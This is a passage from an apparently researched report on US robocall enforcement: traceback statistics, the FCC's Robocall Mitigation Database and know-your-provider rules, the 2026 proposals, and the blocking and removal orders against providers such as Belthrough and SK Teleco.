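| Providers that left three or more requests unanswered | 94 | 77 | 459 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% | 73% (since late 2021) |
| Subpoenas and other official demands received | 198 | 330 | 802 |

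These numbers measure the group's work rather than the amount of illegal calling. The group traces a sample of suspect calls, and a single traceback may represent a campaign of millions of calls. It doesn't trace calls that look lawful, and it relies on outside companies and agencies for many of its leads. It ran 131 fewer robocall tracebacks in 2024 than in 2023, but that doesn't show that robocalls fell, because the group was shifting its effort to scam calls made by live callers. Tracebacks of both kinds together rose from 4,344 to 5,014.

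The group's submission does not give the share of tracebacks that reach the originating provider, which would be the most useful figure. The percentages for callers warned or cut off cover only completed tracebacks, and they count a warning, after which the caller may carry on, together with the loss of service. The drop from 84% to 69% may reflect an unusual 2023. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) cites the group's review of 2022, in which nearly 70% of completed tracebacks ended with the caller warned or cut off.

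The count of unresponsive providers also understates how many failed to answer. It includes only providers that left at least three requests unanswered in the period, so it omits a shell company that ignores one request and then disappears. Even so, the 77 unresponsive providers in 2024 equaled about 11% of all providers identified that year.

The share of tracebacks ending abroad has changed most, falling from about half in 2020 to less than 10% in 2025, according to TransNexus's summary of a presentation the group gave to FCC staff. The group takes the country of origin from what providers state about themselves, including in their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so the drop doesn't establish that the callers have moved to the United States or that foreign ones have given up. Bercu told Congress that some bad actors use networks of shell companies, with throwaway web domains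 and misleading credentials, to look legitimate and domestic.

Some callers abroad also place calls that enter the network inside the United States. They use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and make one source of calls look like thousands of separate phones. The group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024 as part of a special project, and it cautioned that this number reflects its own focus rather than how common SIM boxes are. Choosing to trace more of these calls would by itself lower the foreign share. The fall therefore shows that illegal calls now mostly enter through companies or equipment that appear to be American, which does not contradict Saunders and Frascella's estimate that about half of the callers who impersonate businesses and agencies are abroad.

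The shift from internet calling accounts to SIM boxes helps law enforcement. A SIM box costs more to run, and it usually needs someone in the United States to look after it. The police can arrest that person.

### How concentrated the illegal calls are

Making wholesalers responsible for their customers' traffic works best if a small number of them carry most of the illegal calls. The most direct evidence that they do is a December 2025 filing, quoted by the FCC, in which ZipDX reported that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed and 45 carriers for 90%. By comparison, TransNexus had counted 1,840 providers authorised to sign calls that September.

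The figures describe only the calls ZipDX analysed, which are not a random sample of illegal traffic. As quoted by the FCC, the figures also don't separate carriers that originated the calls from carriers that passed them along. Some concentration would appear even if every carrier were equally careful, because a few large wholesalers handle a lot of traffic of every kind. Showing that the 25 carriers are unusually careless would require comparing their share of illegal calls with their share of all calls.

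ZipDX also has an interest in the subject. It applied to run the traceback consortium in 2022 and withdrew after agreeing to supply the Industry Traceback Group with data from its robocall surveillance tool, according to tlp.law. Commsrisk, a trade news site, has attacked ZipDX for blaming intermediate carriers and saying almost nothing about other remedies in another presentation to FCC lawyers. It noted that ZipDX listed the worst robocallers without saying how long each had spent in prison, apparently because there was little prison time to report. The complaint about criminal enforcement is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding that a few carriers handle most of the calls.

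The traceback data also show that the companies at the caller's end keep changing. Of the 714 providers the group identified in 2024, 275 had never appeared in a traceback before. In 2025 it found an average of 30 or more new ones each month, or at least 360 over the year, and most were in the United States, according to their filings. The FCC says that, in its experience with tracebacks, a disproportionate number of illegal calls come from VoIP providers, although the group does not record which originating providers use VoIP. Some of the new providers are surely honest companies with one bad customer, but others are old operators under new names, so removing one small provider may achieve little.

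If ZipDX is roughly right, the wholesale carriers that these providers depend on are few enough for a regulator to watch individually. The FCC reached a similar conclusion in its May 2026 proposals, saying that the bad providers appear identifiable and that some carriers fail to cut them off anyway. One of its examples was the provider SK Teleco. The National Consumer Law Center had told the FCC that downstream carriers kept carrying SK Teleco's calls even after learning from repeated tracebacks of its part in scam robocalls. Tracing showed these carriers where the calls came from but did not give them enough reason to turn away a paying customer.

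### Who watches the group

The phone industry runs the traceback process and pays for it, and some of the companies that oversee it also carry other providers' traffic. Two trade groups raised concerns about this when the FCC first registered the Industry Traceback Group as the official consortium. The group's Executive Committee then had 13 members, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, and only companies that contributed to its costs could join. The Cloud Communications Alliance complained that the committee consisted of the largest providers. INCOMPAS wanted an independent board and a more open budget, and said that the Industry Traceback Group had charged some providers fees without showing them how it set the amounts.

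The FCC rejected every proposed change. It reasoned that Congress had required neutrality but no particular structure, that the companies paying for the work could reasonably set its policies, and that six of those 13 companies were not USTelecom members. Nobody had alleged that the group had treated a provider unfairly, and the FCC said it could deal with any specific complaint. It also declined to specify when a provider counts as uncooperative, although that label can lead to enforcement action.

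The only full contest for the role came in 2023, when iconectiv, the company that issues SPC tokens, applied. The FCC's *Implementing Section 13(d)* (2023) describes how each side questioned the other's neutrality. USTelecom pointed out that iconectiv's majority owner, Ericsson, had bought Vonage, a large VoIP provider. iconectiv replied that USTelecom was aligned with one segment of the industry, and described the independent directors and twice-yearly neutrality audits it used in another of its regulatory roles. The FCC kept the incumbent because iconectiv had not explained who would govern its tracebacks or how they would work.

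Nobody challenged the group in 2024 or, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025), in 2025, so the yearly selection has put little pressure on it. The group wants a longer term. Bercu asked Congress for five years because the annual process uses resources and discourages long-term investment, and a bill before the House in July 2026 would set the term at three years.

The large networks on the committee have good reason to want illegal callers found, since their own subscribers receive the calls. The greater risk is that the group is lenient with a wholesaler that helps govern it or does business with its members. Outsiders would struggle to detect such leniency from what the FCC publishes. Congress required a yearly list of the providers that took part in tracebacks and those that refused, with any reasons they gave, but not a list of the providers where illegal calls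 started. In 2023, ZipDX called for wider release of traceback findings and complained of "financial secrecy", although it preferred the group to iconectiv.

In its defence, the group points out that nearly 500 providers cooperated with it in 2022, and that by 2023 most members of its Executive Committee came from outside USTelecom. It has also added a formal process for providers to dispute its findings. Rupy, who helped to develop the group, told Congress that federal and state enforcement authorities can look up traceback results directly. This is the strongest part of the defence, because an attorney general who suspects favouritism doesn't have to wait for the group to refer a case, though the results cover only calls that the group has traced.

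Legal risk is one obstacle to publishing more traceback results. Bercu asked Congress to protect the consortium from nuisance lawsuits that aim to undermine tracebacks and divert its resources. The House bill would go further by granting immunity for receiving, sharing and publishing traceback information. Rupy supports immunity because it would encourage providers to help. It would also remove a reason for withholding results, though it would not require anyone to publish them.

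## 2021–2023: The Robocall Mitigation Database and the duty to know the provider upstream

Tracebacks alone do not force a wholesaler to drop a customer that keeps sending scam calls. In 2021 the FCC opened a public register of telephone companies, the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD), and barred carriers from accepting calls directly from any provider not listed in it. Because a provider could hardly do business without a listing, the FCC could attach conditions to being listed. By the end of 2023 the FCC had extended the duty to file in the database to every provider on a call's route and adopted rules requiring each to know the company that hands it calls.

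### How a filing became a condition of access

The database began as a way to supervise providers that were not yet signing their calls. Under the TRACED Act, a provider with an extension of the signing deadline had to run a robocall mitigation program, a set of measures to keep illegal robocalls off its network. The FCC's order creating the database, in the Federal Register (2020), applied this requirement even to providers whose older equipment cannot carry a signature. Every originating and terminating provider had to state whether it had adopted signing fully, partly or not at all, and those with an extension also had to describe their programs.

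The order also gave providers a strong reason to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Requires All Voice Providers to Implement STIR/SHAKEN or Adopt Robocall Mitigation* (2020) explained that the order barred providers from accepting calls directly from any provider that had not certified. The database opened for filings on April 20, 2021, and the ban took effect that September.

If the small VoIP provider that serves the Florida warranty firm never files, no wholesaler may take its calls. The provider can still sign up customers, but they can reach almost nobody. The wholesaler only has to check a public list for the provider's name, not judge whether its traffic is illegal. Kraakman's bouncer applies the same kind of simple test. Emergency calls to 911 are exempt, and carriers must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centers and government emergency numbers.

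This arrangement also gives the FCC a penalty that does not depend on collecting money. If the FCC removes a provider's filing, other carriers must refuse that provider's calls.

The database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's proposed rules, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The filers include VoIP resellers and companies that sell mobile service over another company's network. Resellers without network equipment must file even though they are exempt from signing calls.

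### What a provider must file

An officer of the company signs the filing under penalty of perjury. It contains:

- certifications that a mitigation program covers all the provider's calls, that the FCC has not removed an earlier filing or barred the provider from filing, and how far the provider has adopted signing;
- any official action or investigation in the past two years that found actual or suspected wrongdoing over illegal robocalls or a deficient filing, whether it concerned the provider or a company under the same ownership or management;
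- the provider's current and former names, its address, a contact for robocall problems, and its principals, affiliates, subsidiaries and parent companies;
- its role in the call path, whether it is foreign, and its industry company number if it has one;
- a robocall mitigation plan.

In the plan, the provider describes the "reasonable steps" it takes to avoid originating, carrying or processing illegal robocalls. An originating provider explains how it screens new and renewing customers. Every provider explains how it gets to know its upstream providers and names any outside company that analyses its calls. The provider also commits to answer traceback requests within 24 hours and to help investigators stop illegal callers.

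The FCC has not told providers which steps to take. It wanted them to be free to respond to what they saw on their own networks, and it thought a step that was reasonable for one kind of provider might not suit another. Two similar companies can therefore file very different plans and both comply.

A provider must follow the practices described in the plan it files, and the FCC treats the plan as deficient if the provider knowingly or negligently carries illegal robocall campaigns. But this gives providers a reason to keep their plans vague, since a promise to review every customer's traffic weekly is easier to breach than a promise to "monitor" it.

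### Knowing the customer and knowing the upstream provider

The December 2020 know-your-customer (KYC) rule mainly requires originating providers to take "affirmative, effective measures to prevent new and renewing customers" from originating illegal calls (quoted in National Law Review, *FCC Adopts Additional Rules Regarding Carrier Call Blocking, Safe Harbor and Redress*). These measures must include knowing the customers and exercising due diligence. Mintz (2021) noted that the FCC prescribed no other specific steps.

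The know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule requires a provider to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the telephone companies sending it calls are not using it to put "a high volume of illegal traffic" on the US network. The rule applies whether those companies are foreign or domestic, and whether they originated the calls or only passed them along.

In the Florida example, the VoIP provider must know the warranty firm, the first wholesaler must know the VoIP provider, the second wholesaler must know the first, and the mobile network that delivers the call must know the second wholesaler. No company has to look past the one it deals with directly, so the system depends on every company doing its own check. If the first wholesaler is careless, the second can still detect a problem from its call records, but it has no duty to find out who the warranty firm is.

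The KYC rule has no minimum volume, so it covers even a single illegal call. The KYUP rule applies only to a high volume of illegal calls, which is understandable because a wholesaler cannot pick out every illegal call in mixed traffic. But the rule sets no threshold for a high volume and does not specify whether to measure it by number of calls or share of traffic. A wholesaler that carried 17 million calls in a day, as Articul8 did, could pass on 100,000 scam calls and argue that they were less than 1% of its traffic.

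A provider also has to know which of its customers are providers. A company that opens an ordinary business account and then resells the service looks like an end customer to its supplier. In July 2026 the FCC asked whether customers are reselling service without their provider's knowledge, and whether a provider that lets this happen already breaches the KYUP rule. It has not settled either question.

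The FCC now regards both rules as too loose. In *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), it acknowledged that its general KYC requirement falls short of the rigorous checks needed to protect consumers. It wrote in the accompanying fact sheet that some originating providers "are not doing enough" to know their customers. In May 2026 the FCC also proposed holding providers to the stricter "affirmative, effective measures" standard for upstream companies and requiring them to complete a list of checks.

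### How the rules spread along the call path

The 2020 rules concentrated on the two ends of a call. The KYC rule applied to the company serving the caller, which until then had no general duty to check its customers for illegal calling. The filing requirement applied to originating and terminating providers. It left out the companies between them because the TRACED Act's definition of "voice service" excludes intermediate providers, as the FCC explained in the Federal Register (2023).

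This left a gap for calls from abroad. The KYC rule did not reach the caller's own provider, which was outside the United States. The gateway provider, the first US company to handle the call, did not have to file a mitigation plan because it was an intermediate provider. In its May 2022 order, published in the Federal Register (2022), the FCC found the existing rules insufficient to stop "the deluge of illegal robocalls originating abroad". It required gateway providers to file in the database, adopt a mitigation plan and know the foreign providers whose calls they accept.

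The warranty firm's calls never leave the United States, so the 2022 order did not affect the two wholesalers that carry them. The FCC dealt with domestic wholesalers in two orders in 2023. The March order required all remaining intermediate providers to file in the database. The FCC had previously imported them, so a wholesaler could appear there without having described any safeguards. The order also required a mitigation plan from providers that had fully adopted signing, because signed calls could still be illegal. In May, the FCC extended the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule from gateway providers to all providers, so a wholesaler had to watch its domestic customers too.

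In the March order, the FCC applied the same duties to providers whatever technology they used. It declined to set stricter duties for VoIP providers alone, despite their outsized part in illegal calling.

### Reaching companies abroad

The FCC has little direct power over a telephone company in Manila with no US business, but it can regulate the US gateway provider that buys or accepts that company's traffic. Under a rule in force since April 11, 2023, a US provider may accept calls that display a US number directly from a foreign provider only if the foreign provider is in the database.

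A foreign company that wants to deliver such calls therefore has a commercial reason to file. Its filing must meet the same general requirements as a US company's, including the promise to answer tracebacks, but the company does not have to sign its calls. The FCC can remove the filing through the same procedures it uses for US companies. If the foreign company refuses to file, the FCC can act against any US company that accepts its traffic. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a fine against Voxbeam for carrying calls from an unlisted foreign provider.

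The FCC says its rules affect foreign providers only indirectly and that it may regulate US companies in ways that have consequences abroad. It relies on a 1999 federal appeals court decision about what US carriers could pay foreign carriers to complete international calls. The court held that the FCC does not exceed its authority merely because a regulation has effects outside the country.

The rule applies, however, only to the foreign company that hands the call directly to a US provider. If the Manila company does not want to file, it can sell its traffic to another foreign company that has filed. The gateway provider must then know that second company but might learn nothing about the one in Manila.

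The rule also does not cover calls that display foreign numbers. In 2022 the FCC reasoned that foreign robocalls succeed when people believe they come from US callers, so it concentrated on US numbers. It now worries that scammers will switch to foreign numbers, as in the "one-ring" scam, where they ring a phone once and display a Caribbean number, hoping the person will call back. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to make carriers refuse every call from an unlisted provider, whatever number the call displays.

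Some foreign companies avoid scrutiny by claiming to be American. The FCC believes they rent a server or use a shared office address in the United States and then file as domestic providers.

### The legal basis

The FCC needs authority from Congress for each of these rules, and it cites several statutes because none clearly covers every provider and every call.

Sections 201(b) and 202(a) of the Communications Act let the FCC require just and reasonable practices from common carriers. They also ban unreasonable discrimination, a rule that once made carriers wary of refusing calls. The sections are of little use for regulating VoIP providers, because the FCC has never classified those providers as common carriers.

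The FCC's authority over telephone numbers reaches further. Section 251(e) gives it exclusive jurisdiction over the US part of the North American Numbering Plan, the system of area codes and numbers shared with Canada and some Caribbean countries. The FCC relied on this power in 2017 when it let carriers block calls from invalid and unused numbers. It cites both this power and the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids fraudulent spoofing, to justify the ban on accepting calls from unlisted providers. Section 4 of the TRACED Act supports the mitigation programs, although the Act expressly requires them only from providers with extensions.

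The FCC fills the remaining gaps with its ancillary authority under section 4(i) of the Communications Act. This authority lets it regulate something Congress did not specifically mention if the subject falls within its general jurisdiction over communication by wire or radio and the rule is reasonably ancillary to a duty Congress did assign. The FCC argues that internet calls connected to the phone network meet the jurisdictional test. It adds that if only common carriers had to follow the rules, dishonest companies would send illegal calls through other providers, and common carriers could not keep those calls off their own networks.

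This practical argument is strongest for calls that use US numbers and weaker for the July 2026 proposal to cover all calls. The Truth in Caller ID Act applies to people abroad who call the United States, but a caller who displays a genuine foreign number is not spoofing. The TRACED Act defines voice service by its use of North American numbers, and the FCC asked whether that limits which calls the agency can regulate or only which companies.

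### Filings that described nothing

For years a company could get into the database by submitting a form, whatever the form contained. Filings could take effect before FCC staff had reviewed them, so a wholesaler that checked the database could confirm that its customer had filed but not that anyone had read the filing.

Some filings had no useful content. The FCC (2023) reports that in October 2022 its enforcement staff began proceedings to remove from the database seven providers whose filings identified no steps to avoid originating illegal robocalls. Other companies have uploaded unrelated documents, including a tax document, instead of a plan. One filing contained personal details of someone unconnected to the company. The FCC also lists a screenshot of its own website and a general explanation of how call signing works as examples of an obviously deficient plan.

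False answers are harder to find than missing ones. In July 2026, providers claimed in 6,689 filings to have fully or partly adopted signing, but only 2,143 providers were authorised to sign. Some of the discrepancy may have innocent explanations. The FCC asked whether related companies were filing separately while sharing an SPC token, and whether that was permissible. Its rules also complicate filing for new companies, which need a listing to get a token but may not claim to have adopted signing until they have the token. Even so, a difference of more than 4,500 makes the signing answers a poor guide for a carrier deciding whose calls to take.

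The FCC also suspects that some companies submit dummy filings not tied to any working provider. If the FCC removes one company from the database, the people behind it could resume sending calls under the name on a spare filing. Other companies upload plans that software cannot search, perhaps deliberately, to hinder review.

The FCC estimated that checking each filing takes 75 minutes of work by an analyst, a lawyer and a supervising lawyer. At that rate, checking 11,000 filings once would occupy six to seven people for a year, not counting any correspondence with the companies or investigation of false answers.

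### The accuracy order

On December 30, 2024, the FCC adopted an order to make filings more accurate, and it released the order in January 2025. The published version, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database; CORES Registration System* (2026), sets a base fine of $10,000 for submitting false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days of a change. Either violation continues until the provider corrects it, so the fine can grow daily up to a legal maximum.

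State attorneys general and ZipDX wanted the maximum fine for false filings from the start. INCOMPAS, CCA and the cable trade group NCTA opposed any fine unless the FCC first gave the company a chance to correct the filing or found that the company had acted wilfully. The FCC chose an amount below the maximum, which it can raise for deliberate fraud or lower for a minor mistake. It did not require that companies get a chance to correct a filing before being fined.

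The order also requires providers to confirm by March 1 each year that their information is correct. Attorneys general had found entries that nobody had updated in years. The FCC set up a way for outsiders to report bad filings and added a second login step to the database. It also adopted a $100 fee for new filings and yearly confirmations, based on its estimate of the cost of review. The money goes to the US Treasury and does not pay for reviewers.

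The FCC did not adopt some stronger measures, including its proposal to let carriers block a provider that failed to fix an obviously deficient plan within 48 hours of notice. *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024), the FCC proposal that preceded the order, had also asked about software to validate the data. The FCC did not require such software, but allowed its staff to introduce it if the benefits outweighed the costs.

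Most of the order took effect on February 5, 2026, more than a year after the FCC adopted it, and the fee was still not in force that July. The FCC also turned to removing deficient filings from the database on a larger scale, striking more than 1,400 between January 2025 and July 2026.

### The July 2026 proposals

On July 22, 2026, all three commissioners approved a much broader set of proposals (FCC, 2026). Under the most important one, a provider would not "appear" in the database until the FCC had accepted and published its filing, and staff could reject or hold back a filing that looked deficient or evasive. Carriers could then rely on a listing as evidence of at least some review, though the FCC would need the staff or software to do it.

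The FCC would also replace "reasonable steps" in the mitigation rules with "affirmative, effective measures". It declined to do this in 2022 and 2023, but now calls the existing standard "too lax" because providers can meet it without meaningful safeguards. Plans would have to be detailed and cover all illegal calls, including live scam calls that do not meet the legal definition of a robocall. Providers would also have to certify that they comply with all the FCC's rules on illegal calls. A breach of any of those rules would invalidate the certification and give the FCC a direct reason to remove the provider.

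Other proposals would require each provider to name its human principals, give their contact details, country of residence and citizenship, and appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The FCC also asked whether to require copies of identity documents. These measures would make it harder for a removed operator to return under a new company name, if someone checks the identities.

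The FCC also asked whether a provider should have to obtain a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the provider does not. The bank would then have a reason to investigate the company, and the FCC would be more likely to collect a fine. The National Consumer Law Center supports requiring a letter of credit, a bond or a deposit to ensure that filers are "more than hollow shell companies". A guarantee could be costly for a small, honest provider, and the FCC raised the possibility of exempting companies that have operated for three years.

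The current rule does not say how often carriers must check the database. The FCC asked whether they should check it daily, weekly, monthly or before accepting calls from any upstream provider. It also asked whether removal orders should list a company's other names and its principals, so that carriers could recognise the company if it came back.

Overuse of the database is also a problem. FCC staff have seen companies file despite believing they are only end users, sometimes because their phone provider insists on it. A provider that demands a filing from every business customer protects itself, but it gives staff more filings to review and burdens companies the rules were never meant to cover.

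*FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC had begun four other substantive robocall rulemakings since late March. The database measures remain proposals. Even if the FCC adopts them, providers would not supply the additional information until their next yearly confirmation after the FCC updates its systems, in March 2027 at the earliest.

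## 2022–2026: Orders to block a provider's calls

While its July 2026 proposals are pending, the FCC uses two existing procedures to cut a provider off from the phone network. It can find that the provider failed to stop illegal traffic and issue a final determination order, which requires the companies directly downstream to block the provider's calls. It can also issue a removal order, which strikes the provider from the Robocall Mitigation Database and so bars all carriers from accepting its calls. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau runs both procedures and can issue either order without a vote of the commissioners.

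### The steps and deadlines

The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026), which ended a case against a small Colorado provider named Belthrough, describes both procedures.

A blocking case begins when the Bureau sends a provider a notice listing suspect calls, usually ones that the Industry Traceback Group has traced. The provider has at least 14 days to investigate the calls, block them and any similar traffic, and report what it found. If it believes the calls were legal, it must explain why. The Bureau can issue an initial determination order if the provider doesn't answer, answers inadequately, keeps sending similar calls, or defends calls that the Bureau considers illegal. The provider may respond once more. If that response is inadequate or the calls continue, the Bureau has up to a year to issue a final determination order. Downstream companies must block all the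 provider's calls starting 30 days after that order. The FCC created this procedure for gateway providers in May 2022 and extended it to all providers a year later.

Carriers may be able to block a provider's calls before the final order. According to the FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2025), which opened the Belthrough case, a provider must effectively mitigate the illegal traffic within 48 hours and put effective measures in place within 14 days against customers who misuse its network. If it misses either deadline, any downstream carrier may block all its calls without liability under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules, after sending the FCC a brief explanation. A carrier that blocks the calls still loses a paying customer.

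A removal case begins with a deficient filing. FCC staff normally tell the provider what is wrong and give it time to fix the problem. If the provider doesn't, the Bureau orders it to correct the filing or explain itself within 14 days, and then removes the filing. If the violation is willful, the Bureau can instead remove the filing after ten days' notice. A violation counts as willful if the provider acted intentionally or with careless disregard of the law, so the Bureau does not have to prove bad intent.

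| | Blocking for illegal traffic | Ordinary removal | Removal for a willful violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Suspect calls | Deficient filing | Intentional or careless violation |
| Time to answer the first notice | At least 14 days | Usually 14 days | 10 days |
| Time to answer a second order | 14 days in the Belthrough case | 14 days | No second order |
| When others must stop accepting calls | From 30 days after the final order | Within 2 business days | Within 2 business days |

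A removed provider may not file again unless both the Enforcement Bureau and the Wireline Competition Bureau, which runs the database, consent.

The two procedures overlap because every filing includes a promise to cooperate with FCC investigations and answer traceback requests. If a provider ignores a notice about its traffic, the FCC can treat the promise as false and the filing as deficient. It can then remove the provider without proving that any call was illegal.

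### Belthrough, September 2025 to March 2026

In August 2024, YouMail told the FCC about a large number of robocalls that impersonated internet companies such as Spectrum and Comcast and offered a discount on the monthly bill. One woman who called back was told she could halve her bill by paying $1,440 in advance with four Target gift cards. By September 19, 2024, the Industry Traceback Group had given the FCC records showing that some of the calls had entered the network through Belthrough. YouMail estimated that such callers made about 97 million robocalls in 2024, though the FCC did not say what share came through Belthrough.

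On March 11, 2025, Belthrough updated its database filing and promised, under penalty of perjury, to help the FCC investigate and stop illegal robocallers. The Bureau sent Belthrough its notice on September 10, listing seven calls and asking for a report by September 24. The Bureau received a signed postal receipt on September 24, but Belthrough sent no other reply.

By November 21 the traceback group had linked Belthrough to at least nine more suspect calls, this time from people impersonating financial companies and border protection services. In its traceback answers, Belthrough listed itself as the calling party but also wrote that it had notified the customer "to limit that traffic". These statements contradict each other, and neither identifies the customer.

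On February 19, 2026, the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026) gave Belthrough 14 days to explain why the Bureau should not remove the company's filing or order its calls blocked. Belthrough did not respond, and on March 12 the Bureau did both. The removal order required other carriers to stop accepting Belthrough's calls within two business days, whereas the blocking order alone would have let them accept the calls until April 11.

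Belthrough's two response periods took up only 28 of the 183 days between the notice and the final order. Most of the delay came after the company missed its September deadline, when the Bureau took almost five months to issue another order. Downstream carriers could have started blocking Belthrough's calls two days after the notice, but the nine later tracebacks show that at least one carrier did not.

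### From single orders to mass removals

The FCC issued its first large orders in 2022, one based on call traffic and the other on a provider's filing. In July it ordered all US providers to stop carrying the robocalls of one car-warranty operation, which had made more than eight billion calls since 2018, and such calls fell steeply afterwards. In November it removed a provider from the database for the first time. The provider, Global UC, had uploaded background technical information instead of a robocall mitigation plan, and the FCC did not have to show that the company had carried any illegal calls.

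Removals remained rare for two years. The pre-2025 orders that the FCC cites in its July 2026 proposals removed 15 filings in total, 12 of them in a single order against companies that had uploaded unrelated documents.

The mass removals resulted from a missed deadline. The FCC had expanded what a filing must contain, and every existing filer had to update its entry by February 26, 2024. On March 29, staff emailed those that had not, giving them until April 29. On December 10, the Bureau ordered 2,411 filers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay in the database. They had a final 14 days to respond, from December 17, when a summary appeared in the Federal Register, to December 31.

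The Bureau removed 185 of these companies on August 6, 2025, in the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025). On August 25 the FCC removed another 1,203 in a second order with the same title. Together the two orders removed 58% of the filers the FCC had warned. Some of the others had responded to the warning, and many presumably corrected their filings.

The Bureau removed all 1,388 companies because their filings lacked required information, not because it had proved that they carried illegal calls. The FCC reported that tracebacks had shown each of the first 185 originating a suspect call, bringing one in from abroad or failing to answer a traceback request. In the removal order, the Bureau noted that these companies had transmitted suspected illegal robocalls but said this was not a basis for removing them.

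The Bureau did not find that the other 1,203 companies had transmitted suspected illegal traffic. They include a public utility in Tennessee (the Tullahoma Utilities Board), several small cable companies, and Optus Networks, part of a large Australian carrier. In *FCC First*, a law firm article on later removal proceedings, Rupy (2025) wrote that the roughly 1,200 companies had transmitted such traffic, but the Bureau made that finding in its order against the 185.

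Counting the 1,203 as robocallers put out of business would therefore be wrong. The removals still had some value, because they left fewer stale entries that removed operators could use as spare filings.

Some of the removed companies later returned with permission, including United Internet Services, which signed a settlement with the FCC. By March 2026 the FCC had provisionally readmitted at least 35 companies whose filings still had problems, and it ordered them to fix the filings within 14 days or face removal.

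In September the FCC (2026) announced that it had removed 14 providers that had failed to correct their filings. At least four of them, CFX Business Solutions, Opex Communications, Reachme.com and Skycom Healthcare, were also among the 1,203 removed a year earlier. The FCC had evidently readmitted them in between, which suggests that some companies are removed because they struggle to keep up with the paperwork rather than because they are hiding illegal calls.

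Other orders that autumn concerned providers' responses to suspected robocalls as well as their paperwork. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reported in October that the FCC had ordered carriers to block a company that failed both to address suspected illegal robocalls and to correct its filing. On November 13 the FCC cut off eight providers that had ignored multiple traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Ignoring a traceback request is stronger evidence against a provider than a missing form, because it stops investigators from finding the caller.

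### Chinese carriers and access to numbers

In December 2025 the FCC ordered the Hong Kong arms of China Unicom and China Mobile, together with China Telecom Global, to correct deficient filings and explain why their presence in the database was not contrary to the public interest. Rupy describes this as the first time the FCC had cited national security as a reason for removal. The FCC pointed to the companies' indirect ownership by Chinese state enterprises and to its earlier decisions against related companies. It warned that it might remove them even if they corrected their filings.

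These cases differ from Belthrough's because a provider accused of carrying scam calls can block the calls and keep its listing, but a carrier can't easily change who owns it. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to write national-security concerns into its rules as a ground for removal. It also proposed requiring every domestic provider in the database to declare whether a foreign adversary owns or controls it.

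The FCC can also restrict a company's access to telephone numbers. Since 2015, VoIP providers with FCC permission have been able to get numbers directly from the administrator of the US numbering system instead of through another carrier. In a rule published in February 2026, the FCC (2026) applied the same robocall and national-security conditions to every company with this permission, including those that received it before the conditions existed. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 19 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access, to prevent both scam calls and Chinese cyber espionage.

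A company that loses direct access to US numbers can still get them indirectly, because numbers also pass through several levels of resellers. The FCC has said that this indirect distribution partly enables illegal robocalls.

### How long the calls continue

In the cases with known dates, removal took at least six months from the first warning.

| Company or group | FCC warning | Removal order | Days between |
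|---|---|---|---|
| Belthrough | September 10, 2025 | March 12, 2026 | 183 |
| SK Teleco | December 2, 2025 | June 12, 2026 | 192 |
| 185 filers | March 29, 2024 | August 6, 2025 | 495 |
| 1,203 filers | March 29, 2024 | August 25, 2025 | 514 |

The warning can come late. In August 2026 the FCC (2026) gave nine providers a last chance to answer 51 traceback requests. One of them, Advantage Investors, had ignored 12 requests about calls made in one week of February 2024. The Bureau did not warn the company until September 2025 and took another 11 months to issue the order. If Advantage had stopped sending calls by then, removing it would have protected nobody. A company that exists only to carry one campaign can make its money and close well within the two and a half years that passed between those calls and the order.

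The FCC has proposed to shorten the notice period for willful violations from ten days to five and to treat almost every serious violation as willful. This would help only a little, because the company's time to respond made up less than a sixth of the total time in the Belthrough case. Most of the potential time savings would come from the Bureau starting cases and moving between steps faster. Suspending a provider's filing during an investigation could help more. The FCC asked whether it should be able to do this, and whether carriers would then have to stop accepting the provider's calls.

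Because blocking a provider's calls and removing it from the database are separate procedures, a provider can also stay listed after a blocking order. In 2023 the Bureau issued a final determination order against One Eye, which had not responded to the Bureau. One Eye is on the list of 185 companies that the Bureau removed from the database in August 2025. For about two years, a wholesaler that checked only the database would have found a current listing for a company whose calls it had to block. The Bureau avoided this problem with Belthrough by issuing the blocking and removal orders together.

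### Returning under another name

A removal order applies to a company, but the people behind the company can form another. In 2023 the Bureau found that One Owl Telecom was directly linked to two providers that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three companies had different names but shared personnel, internet addresses and customers, and they kept routing illegal traffic. The order against Belthrough bars the company from filing again without consent but does not mention its owners.

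Operators can also use several companies at the same time. The FCC's *Order to Show Cause* (June 11, 2026) concerned Mexico IP Phone. The Bureau had described the company as "closely affiliated" with SK Teleco in transmitting robocalls that impersonated Walmart. A task force of state attorneys general had already told the company that, in at least 40 tracebacks, it had accepted calls directly from providers that did not respond.

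Mexico IP's filing should have named at least one person as a principal, but it listed only "Mexico IP Phone". The Bureau also found that the company had apparently forged an FCC notice giving it direct access to telephone numbers. Except for the name, docket numbers and dates, the document matched a genuine notice issued to an unrelated company. The numbering administrator reported it to FCC staff. The Bureau gave Mexico IP ten days to respond, and removed SK Teleco the day after setting that deadline. Acting against both companies at about the same time makes it harder for one to take over the other's traffic.

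Three of the nine providers that received the August 2026 order, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, had filed in the database on the same day in April 2024 and had consecutive file numbers. The Bureau did not allege that they were connected, and the pattern could be a coincidence or the result of using the same filing agent. But software could easily flag it for a closer look. Numeracle told the FCC in July 2026 that AI could compare mitigation plans and expose links that a superficial review misses.

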